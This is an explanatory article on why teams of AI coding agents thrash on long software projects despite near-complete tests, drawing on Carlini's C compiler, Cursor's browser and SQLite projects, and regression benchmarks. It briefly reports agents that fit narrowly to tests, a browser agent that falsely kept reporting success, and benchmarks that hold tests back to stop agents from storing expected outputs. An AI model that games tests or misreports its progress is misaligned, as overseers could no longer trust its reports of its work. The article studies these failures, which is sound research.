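# Why long software projects run by teams of AI agents thrash even with complete tests

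## Agent teams, test oracles and what counts as thrashing

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and editing code. Since early 2026, engineers have had teams of these agents work on single programs for days or weeks with little or no human help. Sixteen agents at the AI company Anthropic wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into machine instructions. Much larger teams at Cursor, which makes coding tools, wrote a web browser and a new version of the database engine SQLite. Much of this software worked, but some teams also spent long stretches getting in one another's way, writing the same component twice, or fixing features that earlier fixes had broken. This is called thrashing, which means a lot of activity with little net progress because agents undo, repeat or block one another's work. It happens even on projects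 with excellent tests, where a machine can check at any time whether the program does what it should.

### How a coding agent works

A language model only produces text, so another program has to act on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. If the model replies with a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, the program runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. If the model replies with an ordinary message, the loop ends. The agent therefore stops when the model treats the work as finished, and nothing in the loop itself checks whether the work is complete.

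The harness is the program around the model. On a team project it also starts the agents, gives them their instructions and combines their work, but it can still be very simple. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a harness whose core is a few lines of shell script that start a new session of Anthropic's model Claude whenever the previous one ends.

Every model also has a context window, a limit on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it can read and write in one call. Since each command's output goes back into the prompt, a few hundred tool calls can fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the full record with a shorter one. Carlini's agents lost more than that between tasks, because each new session began in a fresh container (an isolated working environment) with no memory of earlier sessions. The agent had to work out the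 state of the project from the code and from notes that previous agents had left in files.

### Several agents, one repository

A repository is a project's files and the history of every change to them. Most teams keep theirs with a program called Git, which records changes in units called commits. Carlini's sixteen agents shared one central repository, which each agent copied into its own container. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file to a folder of current tasks, named for instance after the part of the compiler that handles "if" statements. If another agent had already claimed the same task, Git forced the second agent to choose a different one. After doing the work, the agent pulled in the others' latest changes, merged them with its own, pushed the result to the central repository and deleted its claim.

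On GitHub, contributors usually propose changes as pull requests, which someone then merges or rejects. Agents' pull requests already overlap there without anyone having planned a team. Xu and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 2,807 repositories and found that 40.2% had agent pull requests that were active at the same time. These overlapping requests made up 79.4% of all agent pull requests in the sample.

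Git can merge most parallel changes automatically, because they usually touch different files or different lines. When two changes alter the same line in different ways, or one edits a file that the other deletes, they cause a merge conflict, and GitHub blocks the merge until someone decides which version to keep. In nearly 42% of the conflicts that Xu and Karthik observed, one side had deleted a file that the other had changed, or both had added a file in the same place.

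Git merges changes by comparing text, though, so it can miss conflicts in what the program does. Suppose one agent renames a function while another, in a different file, adds a call to it under the old name. The two changes merge cleanly, but the program no longer builds. If its tests passed before, this is a regression, which *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a code change that makes a previously passing test fail. A single agent can cause one just as easily. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models on long chains of requests and found that regressions were the most common kind of first failure for every model.

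The standard defence is a continuous integration gate, an automatic check that refuses any change which fails the tests. For teams, it matters which version of the code the gate tests. Cipriani (2022) points out in *It's still not rocket science* that most such systems only establish that the tests pass on the contributor's own copy, which may differ greatly from the shared one. The project behind the programming language Rust tests the merged code instead. According to the rustc-dev-guide's *Testing with CI*, a bot puts approved changes in a queue, builds the merged version when a change reaches the front, and runs the full test suite on it. Carlini added a stricter gate only near the end of his project, after new features had begun to break old ones. A gate can also hold everyone up, since all changes have to pass through it. Lin reports in *Towards self-driving codebases* that when Cursor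 demanded complete correctness before every commit to its browser, one small error could bring the whole system to a halt.

### What a test oracle is

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) splits a test into the input, the program, the output and the oracle, which is whatever decides whether the output is correct. Its running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. The function returns "false" for 1900, which is correct because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The oracle needs a source for the correct answer, which may be a written specification, a separate program that does the same job, or an earlier version of the same program. An oracle based on the code's current behaviour will catch later changes to that behaviour but never a bug that was there from the start.

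*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the standard survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a partial function from test activities (what the tester does to the program and what the tester then observes) to true or false. "Partial" means that the oracle gives no verdict on some behaviours. Real oracles stand in for the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that gives the right verdict on every behaviour and that nobody can have except in trivial cases.

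For long projects, a *complete* test oracle is one that checks all, or very nearly all, of the behaviour the project must have. Barr and colleagues use the word differently. They call an oracle complete if it accepts everything the ground truth accepts, and sound if it accepts only what the ground truth accepts. By their definition, an oracle that passes every program is complete, though useless for building a compiler. A team of agents needs something closer to soundness over all the required behaviour, so that a pass means the program is right.

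Test oracles come in different forms, which determine how agents can use them. If agents can run a test suite as they work, they find out immediately whether a change helped, but only for the inputs that the suite's writers thought of. With a trusted reference program, such as the established C compiler GCC, they can compare results on any input, though they still have to think of the right ones. A held-out suite, which the agents never see, can't guide their work. Graders use it to detect programs that fit the visible tests and little else.

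Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a benchmark developed with the evaluation organisation METR, combines all of these. An agent must rewrite an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original any number of times, and a tool scores the agent's version against visible tests. Each program has hundreds to thousands of test cases, and Epoch AI holds back 34% of them on average, because an agent that could see them all might store the expected outputs in a table. A version counts as a solution only if its output exactly matches the original's on every test.

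Public tests can miss much of what hidden tests cover. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), a benchmark in which one agent extends the same program over 5 to 15 steps, an agent working on web-page layout passed every public test but still sized "floats" (boxes, such as pictures, that text flows around) wrongly. The public tests contained 2 cases with floats and the hidden tests contained 22. The agent could have written more tests, but Zeng and colleagues observe that such tests reflect the agent's own reading of the specification and so tend to confirm a misreading.

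### What a verdict leaves open

An oracle checks one version of the program after it is written and returns pass or fail. The team has to make many decisions that this result doesn't settle.

A failing test rarely shows which line is faulty or which agent should fix it. This is a minor problem while hundreds of independent tests are failing, because each agent can work on a different one. It becomes more serious when a single bug causes all the failures, as Carlini found when his agents began compiling the Linux kernel and all ran into the same bug.

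Agents also can't tell from a list of failing tests which to fix first. One task in Multi-step SWE is a database engine, where indexes make sense to build only once the storage layer works, but a failing index test looks the same whether or not that layer is ready. Carlini gave his agents no central plan, and they mostly picked whichever problem seemed most obvious next.

Tests check only a program's external behaviour, so a brittle patch and a clean design can both pass. Chen and colleagues argue that the difference becomes visible only when the code has to change again. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes an example from Cursor's SQLite project. With the same mix of models, two versions of the harness each produced a database that eventually passed the entire grading suite. One had 64,305 lines of engine code and the other had 9,908, a difference the tests did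 not detect but anyone adding a feature would soon notice.

### Measuring thrashing

Cursor's engineers ran into thrashing with their first team design, in which all agents had equal standing and coordinated through a shared file. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin recalls that the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, with work "churning for long periods of time without progress". Thrashing is easy to recognise from this description, but numbers make it easier to compare across projects.

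The most direct measure is **net tests gained per change**. Let n(c) be the number of tests that version c of the code passes. Take the difference in n between the start and end of a period and divide it by the number of changes merged in between. A thrashing team scores near zero however busy it looks. To compare projects of different sizes, Chen and colleagues put the numerator on a common scale, which they call normalized change. With c₀ as the starting version and c\* as the target,

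$$a(c) = \frac{n(c) - n(c_0)}{n(c_*) - n(c_0)} \quad \text{if } n(c) \ge n(c_0), \qquad a(c) = \frac{n(c) - n(c_0)}{n(c_0)} \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

Suppose the code passes 600 tests at the start and the target version passes 1,000. Reaching 800 gives a score of 0.5, and falling to 540 gives −0.1. A score of 1 means the code has closed the gap with the target, and −1 means every test that passed at the start now fails.

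The net change in passing tests can hide regressions. If forty tests start passing and forty others start failing, the net change is zero, the same as if the agents had done nothing, so regressions need a separate count. Chen and colleagues report the share of projects that a model carries through without any regressions. For most of the twenty models they tested in early 2026, that share was below a quarter. A flat score also does not always mean that the agents are thrashing. In some of Cursor's SQLite runs, scores stayed low for hours while the agents laid broad foundations, then rose sharply.

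**Conflicts per change** measures collisions. One SQLite run on Cursor's older harness made 68,000 commits in about two hours and produced more than 70,000 merge conflicts, roughly one per commit. Lin reads most of that activity as "thrash, contention, churn". For comparison, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AgenticFlict*, replayed the merges of 107,026 agent pull requests on GitHub and found conflicts in 27.67%. That rate is probably high for agent work in general, because their sample excluded every request that had been merged successfully. It also counts requests with at least one conflict, rather than individual conflicts. Counting each conflicting passage separately in the same data gives about three per request, so a conflict ratio is hard to interpret without knowing what it counts.

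Even with the unit fixed, the ratio of conflicts to commits can understate a difference. Cursor's newer harness committed at about a seventieth of the old one's pace and logged fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. If that pace held throughout, there was at most about one conflict for every two commits. That would improve the ratio by perhaps a factor of two, although the total number of conflicts fell about seventyfold. Most of the gain came from agents making far fewer changes to get the same work done.

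The **share of changes later undone** is the hardest measure to define, though it sounds the simplest. Researchers usually follow lines of code after a merge and record when someone alters or deletes them, but a line may be altered to fix a mistake or just to extend a feature. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines from 215 repositories and varied the method of analysis. When the statistics treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 versions of the comparison across repositories showed that code by the autonomous agent Devin was modified sooner than human code. Only 3 of the 22 did when the analysis accounted for the tendency of lines in one repository to change together. A claim that some percentage of a team's work "did not last" therefore deserves suspicion unless it comes with the counting rule.

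All of these measures are calculated per change or track changes, so they miss agents that make none. In Cursor's first design, twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because most were waiting for access to the shared file. Their few commits might still have scored well on these measures. Detecting blocked work also requires measuring progress per hour or per dollar.

### The main cases, by oracle

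The best-documented projects differ a good deal in what their agents could check against, and in how many agents there were.

| Case | Agents | What the agents could check against | What the graders held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | Compiler test suites, GCC as reference, real programs to compile | No held-out suite reported |
| MirrorCode | 1 | The original program, its documentation, visible tests | 34% of tests on average |
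| Multi-step SWE | 1 | Specifications or similar material, plus public checks on many steps | Most of the grading cases |
| Cursor's SQLite | A large team | The 835-page manual | The whole grading suite |
| Cursor's browser | About 2,000 at the peak | Web standards, screenshots, the Rust compiler | No grading suite reported |

Some of these projects have tests that are much closer to complete than others. MirrorCode comes closest, since the original program defines correct output and the agent can check against it at any time. The C compiler's tests are nearly complete for checking whether compiled programs run properly. Carlini wrote that the checker had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem, and he kept adding tests as he saw new kinds of mistake. In Multi-step SWE, the graders have the full oracle and the agent works from a sample of it. In most tasks, the graders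 also re-test what earlier steps built.

Cursor's SQLite project is an extreme case of that split. The harness divided the agents into planners, which break up and assign the work, and workers, which each carry out one piece. None of them had the original source code, a running copy of SQLite or internet access, and Cursor never told them that a grading suite existed. The suite holds millions of queries with known answers. So the project had a complete or nearly complete oracle, but the agents couldn't use it, and the lack of feedback may have contributed when a run went badly.

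The browser project had no complete oracle. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with the engineer who ran the project, Willison (2026) reports that the agents instead had copies of the official web standards, screenshots they could compare with a reference image, and the Rust compiler, which rejects many faulty programs before they run. Trouble in that project is therefore weak evidence about thrashing under complete tests. The two benchmarks have strong oracles but use only one agent at a time, so they can show regressions and forgotten decisions but not collisions between agents. Of the five, only the C compiler project combined a team of agents with a nearly complete oracle.

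## Regressions: why repairs break earlier work

In the C compiler project, agents repeatedly broke old features even though their tests were nearly complete. Carlini encountered this problem late, when the compiler already passed almost everything he could test it on, and he never fully eliminated it.

### The C compiler run

Carlini asked for a C compiler, written in Rust, that could build the Linux kernel. The sixteen agents all ran Claude Opus 4.6, had no internet access, and could use only Rust's standard library. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they read 2 billion tokens, wrote 140 million, and produced about 100,000 lines of code. The project cost just under $20,000.

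The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests. It built a bootable Linux 6.9 for three processor families and compiled large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. Carlini had set the same task for earlier Claude models. Opus 4.5 had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler.

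Near the end, though, new features broke old ones so often that Carlini added his stricter continuous integration gate, one of many human interventions. He put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. One reader quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* pointed out that an engineer had to "constantly redesign tests" and step in when the agents broke one another's work or all got stuck on the same bug.

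The way the agents ran their tests may have let some regressions through before that. Left alone, they would spend hours running tests, so the harness had a fast mode that ran a random 1% or 10% of the suite. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could see whether its own change had broken any of those tests. Different agents got different samples so that together they covered the whole suite. But if a change breaks five tests, a 10% sample has about a 59% chance of including none of them, and a 1% sample has about a 95% chance. The change then goes into the shared repository, and another agent runs into the failures later.

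Even with the gate in place, Carlini "tried (hard!)" to remove the compiler's remaining limitations and only partly succeeded, because new features and bug fixes frequently broke existing functionality. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of what Opus could do. He gives no count of regressions before or after the gate, so it's hard to tell how much it helped. It's also unclear whether the late breakage got into the shared code or only showed up as rejected commits.

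Some of the compiler's limitations were unrelated to regressions. Linux on x86 processors starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and the code for that stage has to fit in 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60, so GCC compiled that stage instead.

The ceiling was also less firm than it looked in early February 2026, when the compiler still depended on GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because the agents' own versions were buggy. Anthropic's repository page for the project, *Claude's C Compiler*, describes a later version that uses its own assembler and linker by default, passes all 237 of PostgreSQL's regression tests, and has built more than 150 projects beyond the main list. Opus 4.6 wrote that code too, so the same model got past at least one of the obstacles with more time. The page warns that nobody has validated the code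 and that the documentation, which Claude also wrote, may contain false claims.

### How a fix for one test breaks another

A compiler puts nearly every program through the same stages. It reads the source code, translates it into a simpler internal form, makes that form more efficient, and generates machine instructions. Changing any stage to fix one failing test also changes how the compiler treats thousands of programs that already work.

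Regehr (2026), whose research group builds tools that test compilers with random C programs, found good examples of this shared code. He ran one of the tools, YARPGen, on the finished compiler and found eleven bugs that made it silently produce wrong programs. Four were in optimisations that replace 64-bit operations with 32-bit ones where the result should be the same. The conditions for making the replacement were too loose, in a slightly different way each time. Two others involved a single helper function that reports the type of an expression. It could return the type the compiler used to store the value, often a 64-bit integer, when the calling code needed the type that the rules of C assign to the expression.

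An agent can fix a bug of this last kind in two ways, and either will make the failing test pass. It can change the helper function, but other parts of the compiler call it too, and some of them may rely on the storage type. Or it can patch only the code that the failing test exercises. That is safer for now, but the next caller will hit the same problem, and the compiler will have two conventions for what an expression's type means.

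Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework and the C compiler Clang, saw signs of such narrow fixes when he read the project's code. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he was impressed overall and compared the result to what a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. But several design choices suggested to him that the agents had optimised for passing tests rather than building general abstractions. He expected the compiler to do poorly beyond its test suite, and thought its list of reported bugs supported this. If he is right, regressions would also be more likely, because a feature that works only for the tested cases needs rework as soon as another feature relies on it more generally, and that rework can break tests that used to pass.

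Regehr's experiment is evidence against the gloomier version of this view. An earlier report had found that the compiler mishandled 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen and 14 of 101 from Csmith, another of his group's tools. For each bug he found, Regehr shrank the program that triggered it to a few lines and asked OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex to fix it and add a regression test. The only guidance he gave was the short program and two reference compilers. After eleven fixes, an overnight run of about 200,000 YARPGen programs found no more errors. Neither did a similar run with Csmith, which he had not used to find the bugs. Regehr notes that the compiler could easily have been too specialised to its original tests ever to handle C in general, and that he had half expected Codex's patches to lead towards chaos.

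Codex made eleven repairs to heavily shared code, and testing with 400,000 random programs revealed no damage. But the conditions were favourable. Codex fixed one bug at a time, with a tiny example of each, and no other agents were changing the code. Regehr also discarded Codex's one bad attempt, a response to a test program that wasn't valid C. The repairs were all bug fixes, whereas Carlini's agents also broke things by adding features.

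The random programs also test only part of what a C compiler must do. It has to reject faulty programs as well as translate good ones. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that this compiler accepts many programs it should reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. The reviewer concluded that it does essentially no type checking. Adding type checking now would probably mean changing code that almost every feature uses, and late changes of that sort are the most likely to break earlier work.

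Repairs are more likely to break earlier work late in a project. Early on, many tests fail because a feature is missing, and the agent can add it by writing new code that little else depends on yet. The failures that remain at the end are mostly ones that earlier attempts didn't fix. Fixing them often requires changing code that many working features share, and by then there are more passing tests to break.

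### A simple model of repair and breakage

A toy model shows how progress can stop just short of 100% even when breakage is rare. The numbers are made up for illustration. Suppose each change repairs any given failing test with probability $a$ and breaks any given passing test with probability $r$. If $p_t$ is the share of tests passing after $t$ changes, the expected share after one more is

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + a(1 - p_t) - r\,p_t.$$

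Progress stops when repairs and breakages cancel out, which happens at

$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+r}.$$

With $a = 0.01$ and $r = 0.0001$, the pass rate settles at 99%. Each change is a hundred times more likely to repair any given failing test than to break any given passing one, but at a 99% pass rate there are also about a hundred passing tests for every failing one. In a suite of 10,000 tests, the average change then repairs one test and breaks another, so agents could keep fixing bugs forever without raising the pass rate. Starting from zero, the project would reach 98% after about 450 changes and then gain only one more percentage point, however long it ran.

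(The match with Carlini's 99% is by choice. He published neither probability, and his team moved on to compiling real projects once the test suite reached 99%.)

Now add a strict gate that refuses every change that breaks a passing test. With about 10,000 passing tests, the chance that a change breaks none of them is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37,$$

so the gate rejects about 63% of changes. In return, the pass rate no longer gets stuck at 99%, because every change that gets through can only improve it. The cost is in discarded work. Each accepted change takes about 2.7 attempts, and when a single failing test remains, it takes about 270 attempts on average to repair it.

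Both the ceiling and the cost of the gate depend heavily on $r$. With $a$ still at 0.01 and a suite of 10,000 tests:

| Chance that a change breaks a given passing test | Pass rate where progress stops without a gate | Share of changes that a strict gate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 99.0% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 9.5% |

In this model, a strict gate also rejects more changes as the test suite becomes more complete, because the suite catches more of the damage. With $r$ at 0.0001, the gate rejects 9.5% of changes if there are 1,000 tests and 99.3% if there are 50,000.

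The 63% figure assumes that tests break independently, but they often break together. A single faulty import can make hundreds of tests fail at once. If the average change still broke one test, but breakages always came in groups of 100, the gate would reject only about 1% of changes instead of 63%. The 99% ceiling doesn't need the independence assumption, because average gains and losses add up the same way however the tests are correlated.

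The model assumes that $a$ and $r$ stay constant, which is doubtful. If the remaining failures are harder to fix, $a$ falls, and at $a = 0.001$ the ceiling would drop to 91%. But a test that broke recently is usually easier to repair than one that has never passed, because the agent can look at what changed since it last passed. The model also treats a rejected change as a total loss, though an agent can often revise it and try again.

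### Measured regression rates

Three benchmarks published in 2026 measure how often agents break working code over a long series of changes. None of them has several agents editing the same code in parallel, so the regressions come from the difficulty of the work rather than from conflicting edits.

SWE-CI gives the agents the most information about the tests. Chen and colleagues built its 100 tasks from pairs of versions of real Python projects, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. An "architect" agent checks which of the newer version's tests still fail and writes up to five requirements. A "programmer" agent then changes the code to meet them. The benchmark reruns the tests, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds. The published release has since grown to 226 tasks, according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

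Even with fresh test results every round, only two of the twenty models got through more than half of the projects without a regression, and both were versions of Claude Opus. The programmer works from the architect's document rather than directly from the test results, so a warning about a fragile feature may not reach the programmer.

Chen and colleagues also found that, over the rounds, regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models, while for 11 each regression affected a smaller part of the suite. They suggest that models resolve the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the hard ones. That fits Carlini's experience, but the evidence is weak. If each model's trend were a coin toss, regressions would become more frequent for 12 or more of the 20 models about a quarter of the time.

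*SWE-Chain* (2026) has agents upgrade Python packages through one release after another, always building on their own earlier work. It covers 155 upgrades in 12 chains, and each step starts a new session with a written specification. Hidden tests from the real release then measure how many of the required behaviours the agent got working. They also give a precision score, which compares the tests for new behaviour that now pass (TP) with the previously passing tests that the agent broke (FP):

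$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}.$$

Across nine combinations of model and coding tool, agents got 44.8% of the required tests working, with a precision of 65.4%, or roughly 53 tests broken for every 100 they got working. At each step, agents had one chance to fix errors that stop the code from running properly with the tests, such as failed imports. Without that chance, average precision was 54.0%, which suggests that a good part of the measured breakage came from a few faults that each broke many tests.

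A smaller experiment used one chain of upgrades to pytest, a Python testing tool. When the specification only described the problems to solve, Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 7.8%, or about twelve broken tests for each one it got working. When the specification also described the expected behaviour and constraints, precision rose to 88.1%, while the share of required tests it got working rose only from 62.6% to 66.1%. The precision of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose similarly, from 9.5% to 92.1%. Both models could do much of the requested work either way, but without the constraints they lacked information about what to leave unchanged. These results come from a single chain, and swings that large probably come from a few changes that each broke much of the suite. Still, a team with a complete visible test suite already has most of the information in the fuller specification, as long as its agents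 run the tests and act on the results.

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how regressions accumulate. They reconstructed the development of seven open-source projects as 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of functionality, and recorded which milestones depended on which. On average, a milestone has about 17 tests that should start passing and 6,218 that should keep passing. An agent that gets all 17 to pass but breaks 0.3% of the others has broken more tests than it fixed.

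Deng and colleagues gave agents a score that combined how many new tests they got to pass with how many old tests they kept passing. Agents scored over 80% when they did each milestone separately, starting from a correct version of the code. When they built each milestone on their own previous work, the best score was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6. The drop was largest on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%.

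The agents did not become worse at writing new features as the project went on. The cumulative measure of new tests fixed kept rising almost in a straight line, while the one for avoiding regressions levelled off. To find out why, Deng and colleagues followed each broken test through the later milestones. In the runs with Opus 4.6, failures inherited from earlier work and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the problems, which they call a snowball effect. A second model classified the original mistakes and attributed about 57% of the events to buggy code in the right place, rather than to missing components or unnecessary edits. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because it depends on a model's judgement.

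In the middle of a project, agents often needed fewer turns to complete a milestone than they did on the same milestone in isolation, because they already knew the code. Near the end, some put in much more effort because they kept reworking the code, while others gave up early. The agents with the worst scores edited the same files repeatedly and rarely ran the tests, so a better test suite would have made little difference to them.

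### Whether stronger models break less

Newer models usually break less of the earlier work. The table compares precision for successive models from the same developer, each in that developer's own coding tool. The two benchmarks average their results differently, so comparisons are mainly useful within a row.

| Models | Benchmark | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | SWE-Milestone | 18.9% | 29.6% |
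| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | SWE-Milestone | 28.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex | SWE-Milestone | 12.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | SWE-Milestone | 25.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | SWE-Chain | 64.9% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 | SWE-Chain | 76.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | SWE-Chain | 72.2% | 80.1% |

Five of the seven comparisons favour the newer model. One of the two exceptions compares GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, with an older model specialised for coding. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the number of tests broken per 100 gained fell from about 54 to about 24. Some of that drop may come from extra computation, because *SWE-Chain* ran Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at a higher reasoning setting than the others. In the toy model, halving $r$ roughly halves the number of tests still failing when progress stops, but the project still stalls short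 of 100%. The SWE-Milestone results are similar, with stronger models levelling off at higher precision but none avoiding the plateau.

Precision also depends on the coding tool. GPT-5.4 had a precision of 72.2% in OpenAI's Codex and 63.8% in the open-source tool OpenCode, a larger gap than some between model generations. All the SWE-Chain runs ended by early May 2026, so they don't include models released since.

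Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the C compiler project with a later model. The closest comparison is *js262 faceoff*, which tests models on building software to run JavaScript. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.9%, against 65.1% for Opus 4.7 and 45.7% for GPT-5.5. With a harness that ran work in parallel at maximum effort, Opus 4.8 reached 92.8% with a quarter of the output tokens it used in its ordinary run, and beat the established JavaScript engine QuickJS-NG on the same tests. These are final scores, so they don't show how often a model broke earlier work and repaired it before the end.

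## Dividing the work: shared failures, locks and merges

A single agent can break working code as easily as a team can, but a team also needs enough separate tasks. For most of the C compiler project, the agents had plenty. At first they had hundreds of unrelated failing tests to fix, and later each worked on compiling a different small open-source program, such as SQLite or Redis. When they started on the Linux kernel, having sixteen agents no longer helped.

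### Sixteen agents, one bug

A test suite produces hundreds of separate results, but booting a kernel produces only one pass or fail. Carlini found that every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and then overwrote the others' changes. The task claims that had kept agents on separate tasks didn't prevent this. Each claim was only a file name, so perhaps agents described the same bug in different words, or claimed different parts of the kernel and still ran into the same bug.

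Carlini got the agents working in parallel again by using GCC, which compiles the kernel correctly. A new test script compiled most of the kernel with GCC and the remaining files, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, those files were fine. If it failed, the agents' compiler had miscompiled at least one of them, and the script could recompile some of them with GCC and test again. Each agent could now track down a different miscompiled file and fix a different bug.

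Suppose, for example, that the kernel has 4,096 files and the agents' compiler miscompiles exactly one of them. The first build compiles half the files with GCC and half with the agents' compiler. If the kernel boots, the problem file is in GCC's half; otherwise it is in the other half. Either way, 2,048 candidates remain. Each further build halves that number, so only one file is left after 12 builds (2¹² = 4,096). Checking the files one at a time would take about 2,000 builds on average.

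Early on, though, any half of the kernel will contain dozens of bad files, so it helps to give GCC most of the files. If 100 of the 4,096 files are bad, a random 1% sample contains one bad file on average, and about 37% of samples contain none. When a sample fails, five or six more builds are enough to find a bad file in it. Different agents draw different samples, so they mostly find different bad files. If sixteen agents each found one of the 100 bad files at random, they would be working on about fifteen different files. With only five bad files left, at most five agents can work on different files, so this way of dividing the work helps less near the end.

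Halving also assumes that a bad file causes a failure by itself, but Carlini still had to deal with pairs of files that worked separately and failed together. This could happen if code in the first file passes a small number to a function in the second without clearing the unused part of the register, the processor's storage slot for the number, and the function then reads the whole register. If GCC clears the unused part when it passes a number and ignores it when it reads one, either file works next to GCC's code, and the kernel fails only when the agents' compiler has produced both.

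With 4,096 files there are about 8.4 million pairs, far too many to try. Plain halving fails as well, because about half the time the first split puts the two files in different halves. Each half then works when the agents' compiler handles it alone, so the search continues in a half with no failure to find. Carlini turned to delta debugging, a family of methods for narrowing down the cause of a failure. One version tests both halves. If both work alone but fail together, it searches the first half while the agents' compiler keeps handling all of the second. The kernel now fails whenever the agents' compiler also handles the first half's file from the pair, so halving works again. The method then swaps the halves to find the other file. The search takes about 24 builds, 11 for each file and two for the initial split.

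### The most a team can gain

The kernel episode is an extreme case of a limit that engineers know from parallel computing. Amdahl's law gives the largest speedup that extra workers can bring when part of a job has to happen in sequence. If *p* is the share of the work that workers can do in parallel and *s* is the number of workers, the speedup is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \frac{p}{s}}.$$

If sixteen agents can share 90% of a project, the speedup is 1/(0.1 + 0.9/16) = 6.4. Even a thousand agents couldn't reach a speedup of 10, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. While one bug kept all of Carlini's agents from getting a working kernel, the share of the work they could divide was close to zero.

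Amdahl's law also assumes that coordination takes no time. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of coordination by giving teams of one to five agents sets of twenty small programming tasks. In some sets the tasks were mostly independent, and in others they formed long chains. When the experimenters assigned the tasks in advance, the median speedup was 1.36, and teams gained more on the more parallel sets, as the law predicts. When the agents chose their own tasks, the median was 0.88, so a typical team took longer than a single agent.

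Agents in the self-organising teams silently overwrote each other by editing the same file at the same time, replaced files that teammates had already finished, and started tasks before the ones they depended on were done. The median run had 19 failed tests along the way, compared with 4 when the experimenters assigned the work. Larger self-organising teams used more tokens but were no faster. However, agents waited longer for their slowest teammate when tasks were assigned in advance. The tasks were small and had known dependencies, so the exact speedups are a poor guide to a project that lasts weeks. But the agents collided even with every dependency written out for them, and a team building a compiler or a browser would not have such a list.

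Nobody assigns the work on GitHub either. Xu and Karthik replayed the merges of 747 pairs of agent pull requests. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same coding agent and 41.7% of pairs from different agents.

### Locks

The obvious remedy is a lock, which lets only one agent at a time work on a task or edit a file. But agents have to take and release locks, and sometimes clean up abandoned ones. In February 2026 an independent developer had six agents (two each of Claude, Codex and Gemini) build a database engine modelled on SQLite. The agents claimed tasks with lock files, much as Carlini's did. Of their 154 commits, 84 only claimed tasks, released them or cleared abandoned claims.

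That 54.5% overstates the overhead, since a claim is a tiny text file while the other 70 commits produced nearly 19,000 lines of Rust. The developer had no record of how many tokens went to either. The project's tests were also thin. The engine passed 282 unit tests, but the agents had written them. The developer didn't run SQLite's official suite because the engine was certain to fail it, in the developer's view. In a later trial with a public collection of SQL queries, the engine passed 64. It failed most of a file of more than 1,000, usually because it lacked a feature the query needed. So the experiment gives a fair idea of how much lock traffic six agents can generate, but it isn't an example of thrashing under complete tests.

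Cursor had worse trouble with locks while building its browser. Lin told Willison that he had started the browser in November 2025 as a personal project. He first gave the whole job to one agent, which lost track of what it was doing and kept reporting success. Next he had an agent map the dependencies between parts, and he manually started other agents to build them. The agents got more done, but the results were hardly better because they couldn't communicate with each other.

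In Lin's first real team, equal agents coordinated through a shared file that they had to lock before editing. He describes agents that held the lock for too long, forgot to release it, or failed while holding it. Some tried to take a lock they already held, and others edited the file without one. More prompting didn't help. Even when agents used the lock correctly, they spent most of their time waiting, and Lin later estimated that twenty agents got as much done as one to three would. He also gave them a tool for waiting on another agent's work, but they rarely used it.

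He then replaced the lock with optimistic concurrency control. Any agent could read the file at any time, but a write failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it. Agents no longer queued for access, and a failed agent couldn't leave a lock behind. But they still had no good way to divide the work and still got confused about who should do what. They also kept to small, safe changes. A large change to a browser touches many files, so it is more likely to conflict with another agent's change, and no agent took responsibility for a difficult feature from start to finish.

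### Planners, workers and the integrator

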